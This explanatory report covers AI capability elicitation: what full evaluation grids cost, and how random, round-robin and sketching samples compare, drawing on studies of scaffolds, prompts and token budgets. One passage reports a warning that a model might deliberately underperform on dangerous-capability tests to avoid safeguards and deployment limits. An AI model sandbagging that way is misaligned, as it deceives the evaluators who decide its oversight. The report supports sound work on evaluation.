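# Random sampling, adaptive search and pruning as substitutes for full capability elicitation grids

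## Elicitation configurations and what it costs to run every combination

Capability elicitation is what evaluators do, after an AI model has been trained, to bring out what it can do. The same language model may fail a problem when given only the question but solve it when given a better prompt, a command line, or a little further training on similar problems. A test score therefore depends on both the model and the setup, which somebody has to choose. If many setups are reasonable, an evaluator can cherry-pick by trying several and reporting the most convenient score, which may be a high one for a sales page or a low one for a safety assessment. The most direct remedy is to run every reasonable setup and publish all the scores, but this quickly becomes too expensive. Cheaper substitutes are to run a random sample of the setups, predict the missing scores with a statistical model, search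 for the strongest setup, or test every setup briefly and drop the weak ones in stages.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* justifies the effort of elicitation mainly by the risk of underestimation, since testers who send a model plain queries may miss what a skilled or malicious user could get out of it. *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, asks only for elicitation to the level that the question requires, which may be typical performance rather than the most a model can do.

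### The four choices

A configuration is one complete choice of prompt, scaffold, generation settings and model variant. A run is one attempt at one task under one configuration.

The prompt is the text that the model receives. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) asked a coding agent to estimate the redshift of galaxies, which is related to their distance, from images. A specialist astronomy model was available in the agent's workspace. Some prompts gave only the task, while others added the specialist model's name, then instructions for loading it, then a full recipe. They scored the agent by R², where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When the prompt gave only the task, the mean score was between −0.43 and −0.71, depending on the time limit. With the full recipe, it was 0.753 under every time limit, the same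 as the specialist model's own score. A recipe this full arguably does part of the agent's work for it, and there is no sharp line between a good prompt and a hint.

The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A simple scaffold might be a command line and a rule for when to stop. More complex ones generate many candidate answers and pick one, or have several copies of the model criticise each other's work. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes HAL, a public project that tests agents, meaning models inside scaffolds, on a common system. The project ran the same models in two scaffolds on a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce the computations in research papers. The scaffold built for that task beat the general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons. On a web-browsing benchmark, also run with two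 scaffolds, Claude models did better with one and OpenAI's models with the other.

Generation settings control how the model produces its output. They include the temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each next word), the reasoning effort, and the token budget (tokens are the words or pieces of words that models read and write). When AISI raised the limit on its hacking tasks from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt, models solved about 8% of the tasks for the first time (*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, March 2026). But when Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, the higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the highest settings will produce the model's best performance.

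The last choice is the model variant, which is either the original model or one that has been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a comparatively small set of examples. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) discuss Toolformer in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It then outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, arithmetic and questions about dates.

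### The five-to-twenty-fold claim

AISI compares the gains from elicitation to those from increasing training compute by a factor of five to twenty. This is very likely based on the review by Davidson and colleagues, who report that most of the techniques they surveyed gave gains equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase.

Davidson and colleagues measure the benefit of a technique as a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C gets a certain benchmark score with the technique, and C′ is the estimated training compute needed to get the same score without it, the gain is C′/C. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on some benchmarks, and they estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train, so Toolformer's gain on those benchmarks is "more than 20".

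Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results rather than running their own experiments, could often calculate only a lower bound, and express little confidence in any single estimate. Most of the gains are also narrow. A model that learns to use a calculator, for example, doesn't improve twentyfold at every task. Some gains are much larger than twenty, and they estimate a gain above 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks from combining cleaner fine-tuning data with majority voting over many answers. The models all date from 2023 or earlier. Even with these limits, the choice of setup can matter as much as a generation of scaling, at least on some tasks. Davidson and colleagues also leave open how much the techniques yield in combination, and an evaluator has to test combinations.

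### Where the idea of running everything comes from

The practice of reporting every combination comes from statistics in the social sciences. A researcher with a dataset must decide which observations to drop, which variables to control for and which kind of regression to fit, and often several answers are defensible. Multiverse analysis means running every reasonable version of the analysis and reporting all the results. A specification curve shows those results in order of size, with the choices behind each one marked underneath. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, tried this on a published claim that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. They listed five decisions, which gave 1,728 reasonable combinations. The estimates ranged from one death fewer to twelve more, and only 37 supported the original finding. When there are too many combinations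 to run, they allow a random subset of a few thousand. Most statisticians rarely need to sample, because another regression on existing data takes only a moment of computer time, whereas another elicitation configuration requires new data and the evaluator pays for every run.

### A list of 1,440 configurations

Suppose an evaluator settles on 12 prompts, 5 scaffolds, 6 bundles of generation settings and 4 model variants (the original and three fine-tuned versions). The candidate list, meaning all the configurations that count as reasonable and that the evaluator could run, then has

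12 × 5 × 6 × 4 = 1,440 entries.

Suppose the test has 100 tasks and each configuration attempts each task five times. The repeats are needed because scores vary between runs of the same configuration. This variation accounted for about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts in the experiments of Wiedmann and colleagues, and even with five repeats the uncertainty about a configuration's mean score stayed wide. Each configuration therefore takes 500 runs, and the full grid, meaning every configuration on the list, takes 720,000. At an illustrative $2 a run, the full grid costs $1.44 million. Running it leaves the evaluator almost no room for cherry-picking, provided that they fix the list in advance, let no result decide what to run, report every run and let an outsider check all this.

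Because the total is a product, adding a new kind of choice raises it more than adding an option to an existing one. A thirteenth prompt adds 120 configurations and $120,000. Comparing three ways of condensing an agent's history when it outgrows the model's context window would triple the list to 4,320 configurations, the runs to 2.16 million and the cost to $4.32 million. Another choice with three options would raise the cost to almost $13 million.

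Varying one choice at a time from a baseline takes 24 configurations and costs $24,000. These are the baseline itself and one configuration for each of the 11 other prompts, 4 other scaffolds, 5 other settings and 3 other variants. If the choices acted independently, this would be enough, because the other 1,416 scores could be calculated by addition.

The choices do not act independently. In the galaxy task, agents with the bare prompt did worse with more time, their mean score falling from −0.43 at five minutes to −0.71 at twenty. Agents with instructions for loading the specialist model did better with more time, rising from about −0.61 to −0.38. An evaluator who tested time limits only under the bare prompt would conclude that more time lowers scores. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that an agent without enough information uses the extra minutes to pursue a wrong approach further. Which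 choice mattered most also depended on the model. For the open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) it was the information in the prompt, while for Claude Sonnet 5 it was the time limit. This is one project with four scientific tasks, so the size of such effects elsewhere is unknown. But a single reversal is enough to show that the 24 configurations can substitute for the 1,440 only if we assume the choices act independently, which may be false.

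### Why some configurations cost far more than others

A flat rate of $2 a run leaves out much of what determines the real bill. The evaluator pays to fine-tune a variant once, then reuses it in 360 configurations, or 180,000 runs. Davidson and colleagues put the compute for Toolformer's fine-tuning at about 0.1% of the original training, and they cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4. At that rate, fine-tuning GPT-4 would cost $50,000, or 28 cents for each run of the variant, and the fine-tuned model need not cost more to run than the original. At 1%, the upper end of the range they call typical, each variant costs $500,000, and three of them cost more than all 720,000 runs together. These figures exclude the labour of the people who do the tuning.

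An elaborate scaffold often needs no training, but the evaluator pays for it again at every run. Davidson and colleagues estimate that an agent that assigns sub-tasks to copies of itself costs about 80 times as much to run on a coding benchmark as the plain model. A large token budget can also raise the cost of each run, though an agent that finishes early costs less. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 a run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive run.

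The example can include these cost differences, using made-up but modest multiples. One of the five scaffolds uses several agents and costs ten times as much per run, one of the six settings has a long token budget and costs five times as much, and a configuration with both costs fifty times as much. The full grid then costs $6.72 million. The 48 configurations that combine the multi-agent scaffold with the long token budget make up 3% of the grid and cost $2.4 million, or 36% of the total.

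Those 48 are the obvious candidates for a budget cut, but they are also quite possibly where the model is strongest, so an evaluator who drops them may unintentionally lower the highest score in the grid. In HAL, for example, Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most expensive models per token in their set, on the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. They ran the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead.

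However, price is a poor guide to a configuration's strength. On the same benchmark, one scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and reached 40% accuracy, while another with GPT-5 cost $171 and reached 42%. The model changed along with the scaffold, so the ninefold difference in cost can't be attributed to the scaffold alone. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation prices, also reports a $22,000 sweep over agent configurations by the Exgentic project, in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold. The prompt affects cost too. In experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues, agents with less information took longer, cost more and scored lower.

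### What evaluators have paid

HAL is the best public record of such costs. Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 a run, close to the $2 in the example. Costs varied widely between benchmarks. One pass, in which a single configuration attempts every task once, cost an average of $13 on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis problems, and more than $450 on Online Mind2Web. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) totals a later and somewhat larger set of HAL's results at 242 passes for about $46,000, or $190 each.

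Other figures from 2026 are higher. *EarlyEval* (2026), using a public leaderboard for software agents, reports several hundred dollars for one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and over $2,200 for the most expensive model on SWE-bench Multimodal. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, a pass over GAIA, a set of questions that require web search and reasoning, costs up to $2,829. A pass over PaperBench, where agents must replicate twenty machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 including grading.

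The full grid takes 7,200 passes, five for each of 1,440 configurations. The last column below shows each published price multiplied by 7,200.

| Evaluation | One pass, one configuration | 1,440 configurations, five passes each | Source of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench, average | $13 | $94,000 | Kapoor and colleagues |
| HAL, average of 242 passes | $190 | $1.4 million | *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* |
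| The running example | $200 | $1.44 million | illustrative |
| Online Mind2Web, average | $450 | $3.2 million | Kapoor and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Multimodal, costliest model | $2,200 | $15.8 million | *EarlyEval* |
| PaperBench | $9,500 | $68.4 million | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |

Nobody has proposed running 1,440 configurations on PaperBench, but repeats alone can multiply the cost of an evaluation. HAL spent $40,000 running each of its combinations once. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that running each one eight times would have cost about $320,000, without adding any prompts or scaffolds.

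It is hard to predict whether these prices will rise or fall. Tokens get cheaper, sometimes abruptly. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. But evaluators have reason to let agents use many more tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes experiments with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, between ten and a thousand times the usual defaults. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software-engineering tasks by about 25%. It also reports that, roughly, an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. If evaluators move to longer tasks as models improve, the cost of a run may not fall even if token prices do.

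Using fewer tasks saves less on agent evaluations than on older benchmarks, in which a model answers fixed questions. On those benchmarks, researchers have cut the computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. For agents, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a reduction by a factor of 2 to 3.5, from keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier attempts solved. In the example, this lowers the cost from $1.44 million to between $410,000 and $720,000. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still considers it an open research question whether a cheaper version of an evaluation counts as good practice.

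Wiedmann and colleagues ran a full grid on a small scale, with four levels of information in the prompt, three ways of handling the model's reasoning, four strengths of instruction to check the answer, three time limits and three model sizes. That made 432 configurations, or 8,640 runs with five repeats on each of four tasks. Their average costs ranged from 11 to 42 cents a run depending on the task, which puts the whole grid at about $2,000. They used open-weight models on their own hardware and stopped every agent within twenty minutes. With 100 tasks and the same five repeats, the grid would cost about $50,000 at their prices, and $2.16 million at the $10 a run that AISI paid for its long hacking attempts.

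## The case for running and reporting every combination

When an evaluator reports every combination in a grid, readers don't have to trust the evaluator's choice of setup. Simonsohn and colleagues make the same argument about data analysis. A researcher who publishes only a few analyses has an interest in choosing those that tell a good story. Even if each one is reasonable, readers can't tell whether it is typical or just the most flattering one available. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher still uses judgement to draw up the list, leaving out analyses that are invalid or duplicate another, but then reports every analysis on it.

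After the journal published the hurricane study, it printed four letters from critics proposing other analyses in which the effect of feminine names disappeared. Simonsohn and colleagues point out that it could have printed nearly 1,700 such letters, and 37 replies defending the finding. Running every analysis also allows a test that no single analysis does. They shuffled the hurricanes' names 500 times, to remove any real connection between names and deaths, and ran all 1,728 analyses on each shuffled dataset. In 425 of the 500, at least 37 analyses were statistically significant, so the 37 in the real data are no more than chance would produce. Running every analysis can also support a finding. They did this for a well-known experiment in which employers called back fewer applicants with distinctively Black names, and 85 of 90 reasonable analyses gave a significant result.

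Committing publicly to one configuration before testing would take fewer runs and stop the evaluator from choosing a configuration by its results. But that configuration may happen to be unusually weak or strong, and nobody would find out. Simonsohn and colleagues make the same objection to registering a single analysis in advance, and suggest registering the whole set.

The comparison with statistics is imperfect. The 1,728 regressions are all attempts to answer the same question about the same storms, so a result that only a few odd combinations produce is suspect. Elicitation configurations, however, differ in what they enable the model to do. A model that breaks into a server with one scaffold but fails with the other four can still break into the server. The highest-scoring row of the grid may therefore be the main finding, provided its score isn't luck. Showing the other rows helps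 readers judge this, because they can see whether similar configurations score almost as high.

### Cherry-picking in both directions

A researcher who wanted to show that feminine names make hurricanes less deadly could have found twenty reasonable analyses of the hurricane data to support the claim. Evaluators have the same freedom when they choose which elicitation results to report, and some people have reasons to overstate or understate a model's capabilities.

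A developer seeking clearance to release a model benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a catalogue of ways in which models might behave strategically, notes that high scores can trigger mandatory evaluations, reporting requirements and limits on deployment, and warns that a model might underperform on purpose to avoid them. The developer has the same incentive, and can often keep a score down without the model's cooperation by using a plain prompt and a basic scaffold, which both look like ordinary choices. A company selling an agent benefits from a high score, as does someone warning about the agent's misuse. These incentives are not evidence that any particular evaluator has deliberately lowered or raised a score.

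Suppose that 72 of the 1,440 configurations in the example score above the level at which the developer would have to add safeguards, and the other 1,368 score below it. The developer could truthfully cite any of the 1,368 to support a release, and a critic could cite any of the 72 to oppose it. Requiring evaluators to report the highest score they found would help only in part, because a developer could avoid testing the configurations where the model is strong. Running every configuration and publishing all 1,440 scores prevents both selective testing and selective reporting. The two sides may still disagree about which scores should count, but neither can support its case by leaving scores out.

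### Four conditions

No published standard specifies what an evaluator must do to rule out cherry-picking. The four conditions below are a provisional test, and others might reasonably choose different ones.

1. The evaluator fixes the candidate list in advance.
2. Results do not decide what the evaluator runs.
3. The evaluator reports every run.
4. An outsider can check the other three.

The full grid meets the second condition almost by definition, because every configuration on the list has to run regardless of the results. Meeting the first requires a dated public document, which can be short. The 1,440 configurations in the example come from only 27 options, so the document can list the options and readers can work out the combinations.

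The grid has its biggest advantage on the third and fourth conditions, because a reader can check for omissions by counting. Suppose early results show that the model does best in one of the five scaffolds, and an evaluator who wants a low score drops it. That removes 12 × 6 × 4 = 288 configurations, so the published table has 1,152 rows instead of the promised 1,440. Dropping only the 48 most expensive configurations leaves 1,392. A reader can notice either gap without knowing anything about scaffolds. If the evaluator had promised only the best score from "a range of prompts and scaffolds", a reader could not detect the same omission.

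Counting the rows in the table won't reveal every kind of misreporting. An evaluator could run a configuration twice and keep the more convenient result, or invent a row, and the table would still have 1,440 rows. A sceptic who reran the grid to check would have to pay for every run again, so outsiders depend heavily on the evaluator's records.

### A recent grid, and how complete it was

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models in four setups on four safety benchmarks. In the first setup, the model answered directly. In the second, ReAct, it could reason in steps and use a few simple tools. The third added a critic, a second copy of the model that reviewed the answer before the first copy revised it. The fourth, map-reduce, split each question into parts, answered each part in a separate call to the model, and combined the answers. The benchmarks measured social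 bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinions) and how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar.

Six models, four setups and four benchmarks make 96 cells. With 2,617 questions for each model and setup, the planned total was 62,808 answers. Gringras describes the data collection as fully crossed but analyses only 60,112 answers, and the paper's overview of its datasets lists the main study as "not fully crossed". Most of the gap comes from the four cells for Gemini 3 Pro on sycophancy. Gringras excluded those 2,000 answers because they came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another 625 answers were empty, 66 had the wrong prompt on record, and the automated judge couldn't score 5. These exclusions account for all 2,696 missing answers and leave 92 of the 96 cells.

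Gringras registered the design before collecting data, but later added the sixth model and the sycophancy benchmark, and mistakenly gave the scaffolded setups half the planned output limit. The study therefore doesn't strictly meet the first condition, but the paper lists these changes, so readers can judge how much they matter.

### What a single best score hides

The overall average share of safe answers was 75.9% when models answered directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The results for sycophancy look quite different from these averages, which alone would suggest that map-reduce makes models less safe and the other scaffolds hardly matter. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each model resisted agreeing with the user.

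| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 |

Map-reduce barely changes the average score, but it lowers Opus by 16.8 percentage points and raises Llama 4 by 18.8, which narrows the gap between them from 38 points to 2.4. Reporting only Opus's best score, 50.2%, would hide the fact that a different scaffold lowers it to 32.2%. Testing map-reduce on a single model would lead to a conclusion that is wrong for another.

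Gringras also estimated how much of the variation in individual answers each choice accounts for. The choice of benchmark accounted for 15.1%, mostly because some tests are harder than others. The scaffold alone accounted for 0.5%, and the way its effect changed from one benchmark to another accounted for 1.5%. A scaffold's effect therefore depended more on the benchmark than on the scaffold itself, and an evaluator who varies one choice at a time would miss this.

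The pattern in the grid also helped to identify its cause. Map-reduce lowered scores most on two multiple-choice tests, cutting truthfulness from 83.5% to 64.2%, but raised the score on the test of harmful and harmless requests. Gringras traced a sample of the calls and found that splitting up the questions usually removed the answer options, which appeared in only 8 of 423 calls that handled part of a question. On a sample of 200 questions, restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4. A good part of the apparent loss of safety therefore probably came from posing questions without their answer options.

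A smaller study in the same paper compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 220 questions across five models and two setups, for a total of 4,400 answers. Open-ended answers scored 19.6 points higher on sycophancy and 4.8 points higher on bias, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 came first in multiple choice, with 57% to Opus's 42%, while Opus came first in open-ended answers, with 75% to 60%, so the seller of either model could truthfully claim the top score by reporting only one format. A program matched the multiple-choice answers to a key while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the differences combine the effects of format and scoring. Gringras also did not test each format with each of the main study's scaffolds. The second setup gave each call the whole question, so these results don't show how format interacts with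 map-reduce as the main study used it.

Applying these results to capability elicitation also requires extrapolation. Gringras tested no dangerous capabilities, used simple scaffolds, and built the test software mainly with Opus, one of the models under test. When Opus is excluded, the average loss from map-reduce falls from 7.3 points to 5.6. The study is good evidence that averages and best scores can hide large interactions, but weaker evidence about how large those interactions would be on, say, hacking tasks.

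A full grid also records failures. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) reanalysed three published social-science studies in 144, 324 and 960 ways. One of the studies had used language models to detect personality traits in politicians' statements. In the reanalysis, one model failed to classify more than half of the texts, another failed completely in 36 combinations, and the failures fell unevenly across political parties. Linde and colleagues note that published studies rarely mention such failures. An evaluator whose agent crashes in some scaffolds is similarly tempted to omit those results, and a reader who doesn't see them can't ask whether the model was too weak or the scaffold was broken.

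### Options off the list, and too few runs in each cell

The grid covers only the options that someone listed. Simonsohn and colleagues accept that no researcher can think of every reasonable analysis in one sitting, and Linde and colleagues add that choosing what goes into the set gives the researcher a new kind of freedom. For example, an evaluator could pad the list with weak configurations. Even something as basic as the scoring rule can be left out, and it is not among the four choices in the example. An earlier version of Gringras's paper detected refusals by searching for keywords. Gringras later checked five exploratory findings with a language model as judge, and the keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. A problem like this would not show up in a table of all 1,440 rows, because the same scoring rule would affect every row.

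The other limit is the budget. Suppose the evaluator has $144,000, a tenth of the cost of the full grid, and still wants to cover every configuration. That pays for 72,000 runs, or 50 for each configuration instead of 500. If a configuration truly succeeds half the time, and the runs are independent, its measured score will usually be within about 14 points of the truth, compared with about 4 points for 500 runs. Gringras calculated that even with 500 questions per cell, a drop of about 6 points from a score of 90% would be statistically significant only four times in five.

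A thin grid can still show which choices matter and how they interact in pairs, even though each configuration's result is almost useless on its own. Each scaffold appears in 288 configurations, so its average rests on 14,400 runs and is accurate to within about 1 point on the tasks tested. Each pairing of a scaffold with a prompt appears in 24 configurations, or 1,200 runs, so its average is accurate to within about 3 points. But a thin grid is a poor way to find out which of the 1,440 configurations is the strongest or how strong it is, and for a dangerous capability that may be all the evaluator needs to know. For the same $144,000, the evaluator could give the full 500 runs to 144 configurations and leave the other 1,296 untested.

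## The case for running a random sample of configurations

An evaluator who can thoroughly test only part of the candidate list could cherry-pick that part. One remedy is to choose it at random. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson allow a large random subset in both their 2015 paper and its published version, *Specification curve analysis* (2020). Linde and colleagues also allow this when running everything isn't feasible.

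In elicitation, the evaluator would publish the candidate list, number the configurations from 1 to 1,440, and have a computer randomly draw, say, 60 of them before running any of them. The draw starts from a seed, a number that determines the random number generator's output, so anyone with the list and the seed can reproduce the same 60.

A random draw gives every configuration the same chance of being chosen, whatever the evaluator knows or hopes. The computer makes the draw before any scores exist, so scores cannot affect it. Registering 60 hand-picked configurations in advance would also prevent scores from affecting the choice, but evaluators usually have some prior knowledge. They may know from an earlier model or a few trial runs which scaffolds work well, and could register 60 weak configurations before seeing any results for the new model.

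Linde and colleagues nevertheless prefer picking by hand when each analysis takes a lot of resources. They recommend registering in advance a small set of the most important combinations, which neuroscientists call a mini-multiverse. They concede that this lets the researcher choose a convenient set. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) warn of the same problem in *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*. Sixty configurations picked by an impartial expert will probably include stronger ones than 60 picked at random, but readers have to trust that the person choosing was both expert and impartial.

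### Sixty configurations out of 1,440

The sample takes 60 × 500 = 30,000 runs, which is 4.2% of the full grid, and costs $60,000 at $2 a run. Suppose the true scores of the 1,440 configurations vary with a standard deviation of 0.10, on a scale where 1 means solving every task. The standard error of the sample's mean score, which is roughly how far it will typically be from the mean of the full grid, is then about

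0.10 / √60 ≈ 0.013.

The sample mean will usually be within 2.5 percentage points of the full grid's mean.

The number of configurations on the list hardly affects the cost or accuracy of a random sample. Adding the three ways of condensing an agent's history triples the cost of the full grid, but a sample of 60 still costs $60,000 and its mean is just as accurate. This is probably the best argument for random sampling, because evaluators who don't have to run every configuration have no financial reason to leave reasonable options off the list.

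To find the chance of including a strong configuration, it is easiest to work out the chance of missing them all. The top 5% of the list is 72 configurations, which leaves 1,368 others. The first draw misses the top 5% with probability 1,368/1,440, the second then misses it with probability 1,367/1,439, and so on for 60 draws:

(1,368/1,440) × (1,367/1,439) × … × (1,309/1,381) ≈ 0.0431.

The sample therefore has about a 96% chance of including at least one of the 72, and on average it includes three. Its chance of including the single strongest configuration is 60/1,440, or 4.2%. The table repeats the calculation for other groups and for the $144,000 budget, which pays for 144 configurations.

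| At least one configuration from | Number on the list | Sample of 60 | Sample of 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the top 10% | 144 | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| the top 5% | 72 | 96% | over 99.9% |
| the top 1% | 14 | 45% | 77% |
| the single strongest | 1 | 4.2% | 10% |

On average, the strongest configuration in a sample of 60 is only about the 24th strongest on the list. If the true scores follow a bell curve, it typically scores about 10 points below the best configuration on the list.

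In the earlier example, 72 configurations scored above the level at which the developer would have to add safeguards, and a sample of 60 would very probably include at least one of them. If only 14 configurations were above that level, more than half of all samples would miss every one. An evaluator who finds none in the sample can therefore conclude only that, by the usual 95% standard, the list contains at most 68 such configurations.

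Simonsohn and colleagues suggest a "large random subset" of a few thousand analyses, which is more than the whole candidate list in the example, so their endorsement doesn't automatically extend to a sample of 60. A sample of 3,000 from a very long list gives about the same assurance about the top 0.1% as a sample of 60 gives about the top 5%.

Spreading the same 30,000 runs over the entire list would give about 21 runs per configuration. The overall mean would be more accurate because no configuration is left out. But each score would be uncertain by about 21 points in either direction, compared with about 4 in the sample, so the scores would be a poor guide to how many configurations are truly above a threshold. The sample, however, is poor at detecting interactions. Twelve prompts and five scaffolds make 60 pairings, so a sample of 60 configurations contains an average of one per pairing,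 which is too few to detect a reversal like the one in the galaxy task.

### Three ways to draw the sample

Uniform sampling gives every configuration the same chance of selection. Each of the twelve prompts then appears five times in the sample on average, but the counts vary, and typically one prompt appears fewer than three times.

The problem is worse when some combinations are impossible. Suppose one of the five scaffolds has a built-in prompt and works with only one of the twelve prompts. It then accounts for 24 of the 1,176 possible configurations, and a uniform sample of 60 has a 28% chance of including none of them, in which case the evaluator would learn nothing about that scaffold.

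In *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses*, Liu, Althoff and Heer (2023) tested two methods that give rare options a better chance of being sampled. They developed both for statistical analyses, but the methods need only a list of choices and options, so an evaluator could use them for elicitation unchanged.

The simpler method is round-robin sampling, a form of stratified sampling. The evaluator draws separately from each group of configurations that share an option.

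1. Take the first option of the first choice, such as the first prompt, and draw one configuration at random from all those that use it.
2. Do the same for the next prompt, then for every scaffold, every bundle of settings and every model variant, never drawing the same configuration twice.
3. When every option has had a turn, start another round, and continue until the budget runs out.

The example has 27 options, so each round draws 27 configurations. A sample of 60 covers two full rounds and part of a third, so every option appears at least twice, including the scaffold with the built-in prompt.

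The other method, which Liu and colleagues call sketching, favours the configurations that are most informative about the effects of the options. It starts from a simple model in which a configuration's score is the sum of a separate contribution from each of its options, plus an error. A configuration has high leverage if its own score would strongly influence the estimates of those contributions, which is usually the case when few others on the list share its options. To calculate leverage, the evaluator codes each configuration as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each option it uses, and stacks the rows into a matrix X. A standard decomposition, X = UΛVᵀ, gives the leverage of configuration i as

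lᵢ = (UUᵀ)ᵢᵢ.

The leverages add up to d, the number of contributions the model can estimate separately (24 in the example). Sketching draws configuration i with probability lᵢ/d. These probabilities depend only on the list of configurations, not the scores, so results still do not affect which configurations the evaluator runs.

On the complete list of 1,440 configurations, every configuration has the same leverage, so sketching gives each the same chance of being drawn as uniform sampling does. The two methods differ only when the list has gaps. On the list of 1,176, sketching is about 2.4 times as likely to draw a configuration with the unusual scaffold as any other configuration. This raises the scaffold's share of the draws from 2.0% to 4.8% and lowers the chance that a sample of 60 misses it from 28% to 5%.

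Both methods overrepresent rare options on purpose, which biases a plain average. Liu and colleagues correct this by weighting each score. The weight is the probability of drawing that configuration under uniform sampling, divided by the probability of drawing it under the method actually used:

weighted mean = (1/m) × Σ yᵢ × (1/n) / gᵢ

Here m is the size of the sample, n is the length of the list, yᵢ is the score of configuration i, and gᵢ is the probability that the method draws it. For sketching, gᵢ is lᵢ/d. Round robin can draw a configuration on the turn of its prompt, scaffold, settings or model variant, so Liu and colleagues calculate gᵢ by adding the probabilities of these events and correcting for the overlaps.

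Suppose every configuration with the unusual scaffold scores 0.80 and every other one scores 0.40. The true mean over the 1,176 configurations is 0.408. A sketching sample of 60 that includes three of the unusual configurations averages 0.420 before weighting. Sketching gives each of those three scores a weight of 0.42 and each of the other 57 a weight of 1.03, which brings the average back to 0.408. When Liu and colleagues tested this correction on simulated data, it made both methods about as accurate as uniform sampling for estimating the mean. The weights don't correct the highest score in the sample, which still depends on which configurations were drawn.

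The same kind of weighting could reduce spending on expensive configurations. Under the uneven prices in the earlier example, a sample of 60 costs $280,000 on average. About $100,000 of that pays for two of the 48 configurations that combine the multi-agent scaffold with the long token budget. An evaluator could draw from those 48 at half the normal rate and give their scores double weight. This would save about $50,000 without biasing the average score, but the average would be noisier and the sample would be more likely to include none of the 48.

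### How much of the list is enough

Liu and colleagues measured how much of a multiverse each method had to run before it correctly identified which choices affected the results. They built five synthetic datasets, each with one difficulty found in real analyses, such as a rare option or a choice with 50 options. A sixth dataset came from a real study in which several teams analysed the same records of scholarly debates. It had 2,977 analyses and seven choices with complicated dependencies between them.

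They tested each method on each dataset 200 times with different seeds, adding analyses until the sample met three criteria:

- The estimated importance of each choice had a correlation above 0.95 with its importance in the full multiverse.
- The choices that mattered were in exactly the right order.
- Every option appeared in at least three of the analyses.

They measured a choice's importance with the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the whole distribution of results under each option rather than just the averages. The table gives the average share of the multiverse each method needed on four of the six datasets.

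| Dataset | Round robin | Sketching | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| One important choice with a rare, influential option | 9.5% | 9.4% | 20.2% |
| One important choice with 50 options | 18.4% | 41.6% | 48.0% |
| Several rare options, only one of them influential | 7.7% | 15.5% | slightly more than sketching |
| Real study, 2,977 analyses | 9.7% | 10.4% | 16.2% |

In the real study, this comes to about 289 analyses for round robin, 310 for sketching and 482 for uniform sampling. Round robin did especially well when one choice had 50 options, because it cycles through every option, whereas the other methods reach the last few only by chance.

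Neither method beat uniform sampling on the other two datasets. In one of them, two choices interacted, so the effect of each depended on the other. Sketching assumes that contributions add up, and was no better at detecting the interaction. Adding every pairwise interaction to its model reduced the number of analyses it needed by only 3%. This is discouraging for elicitation, where prompts, scaffolds and time limits interact.

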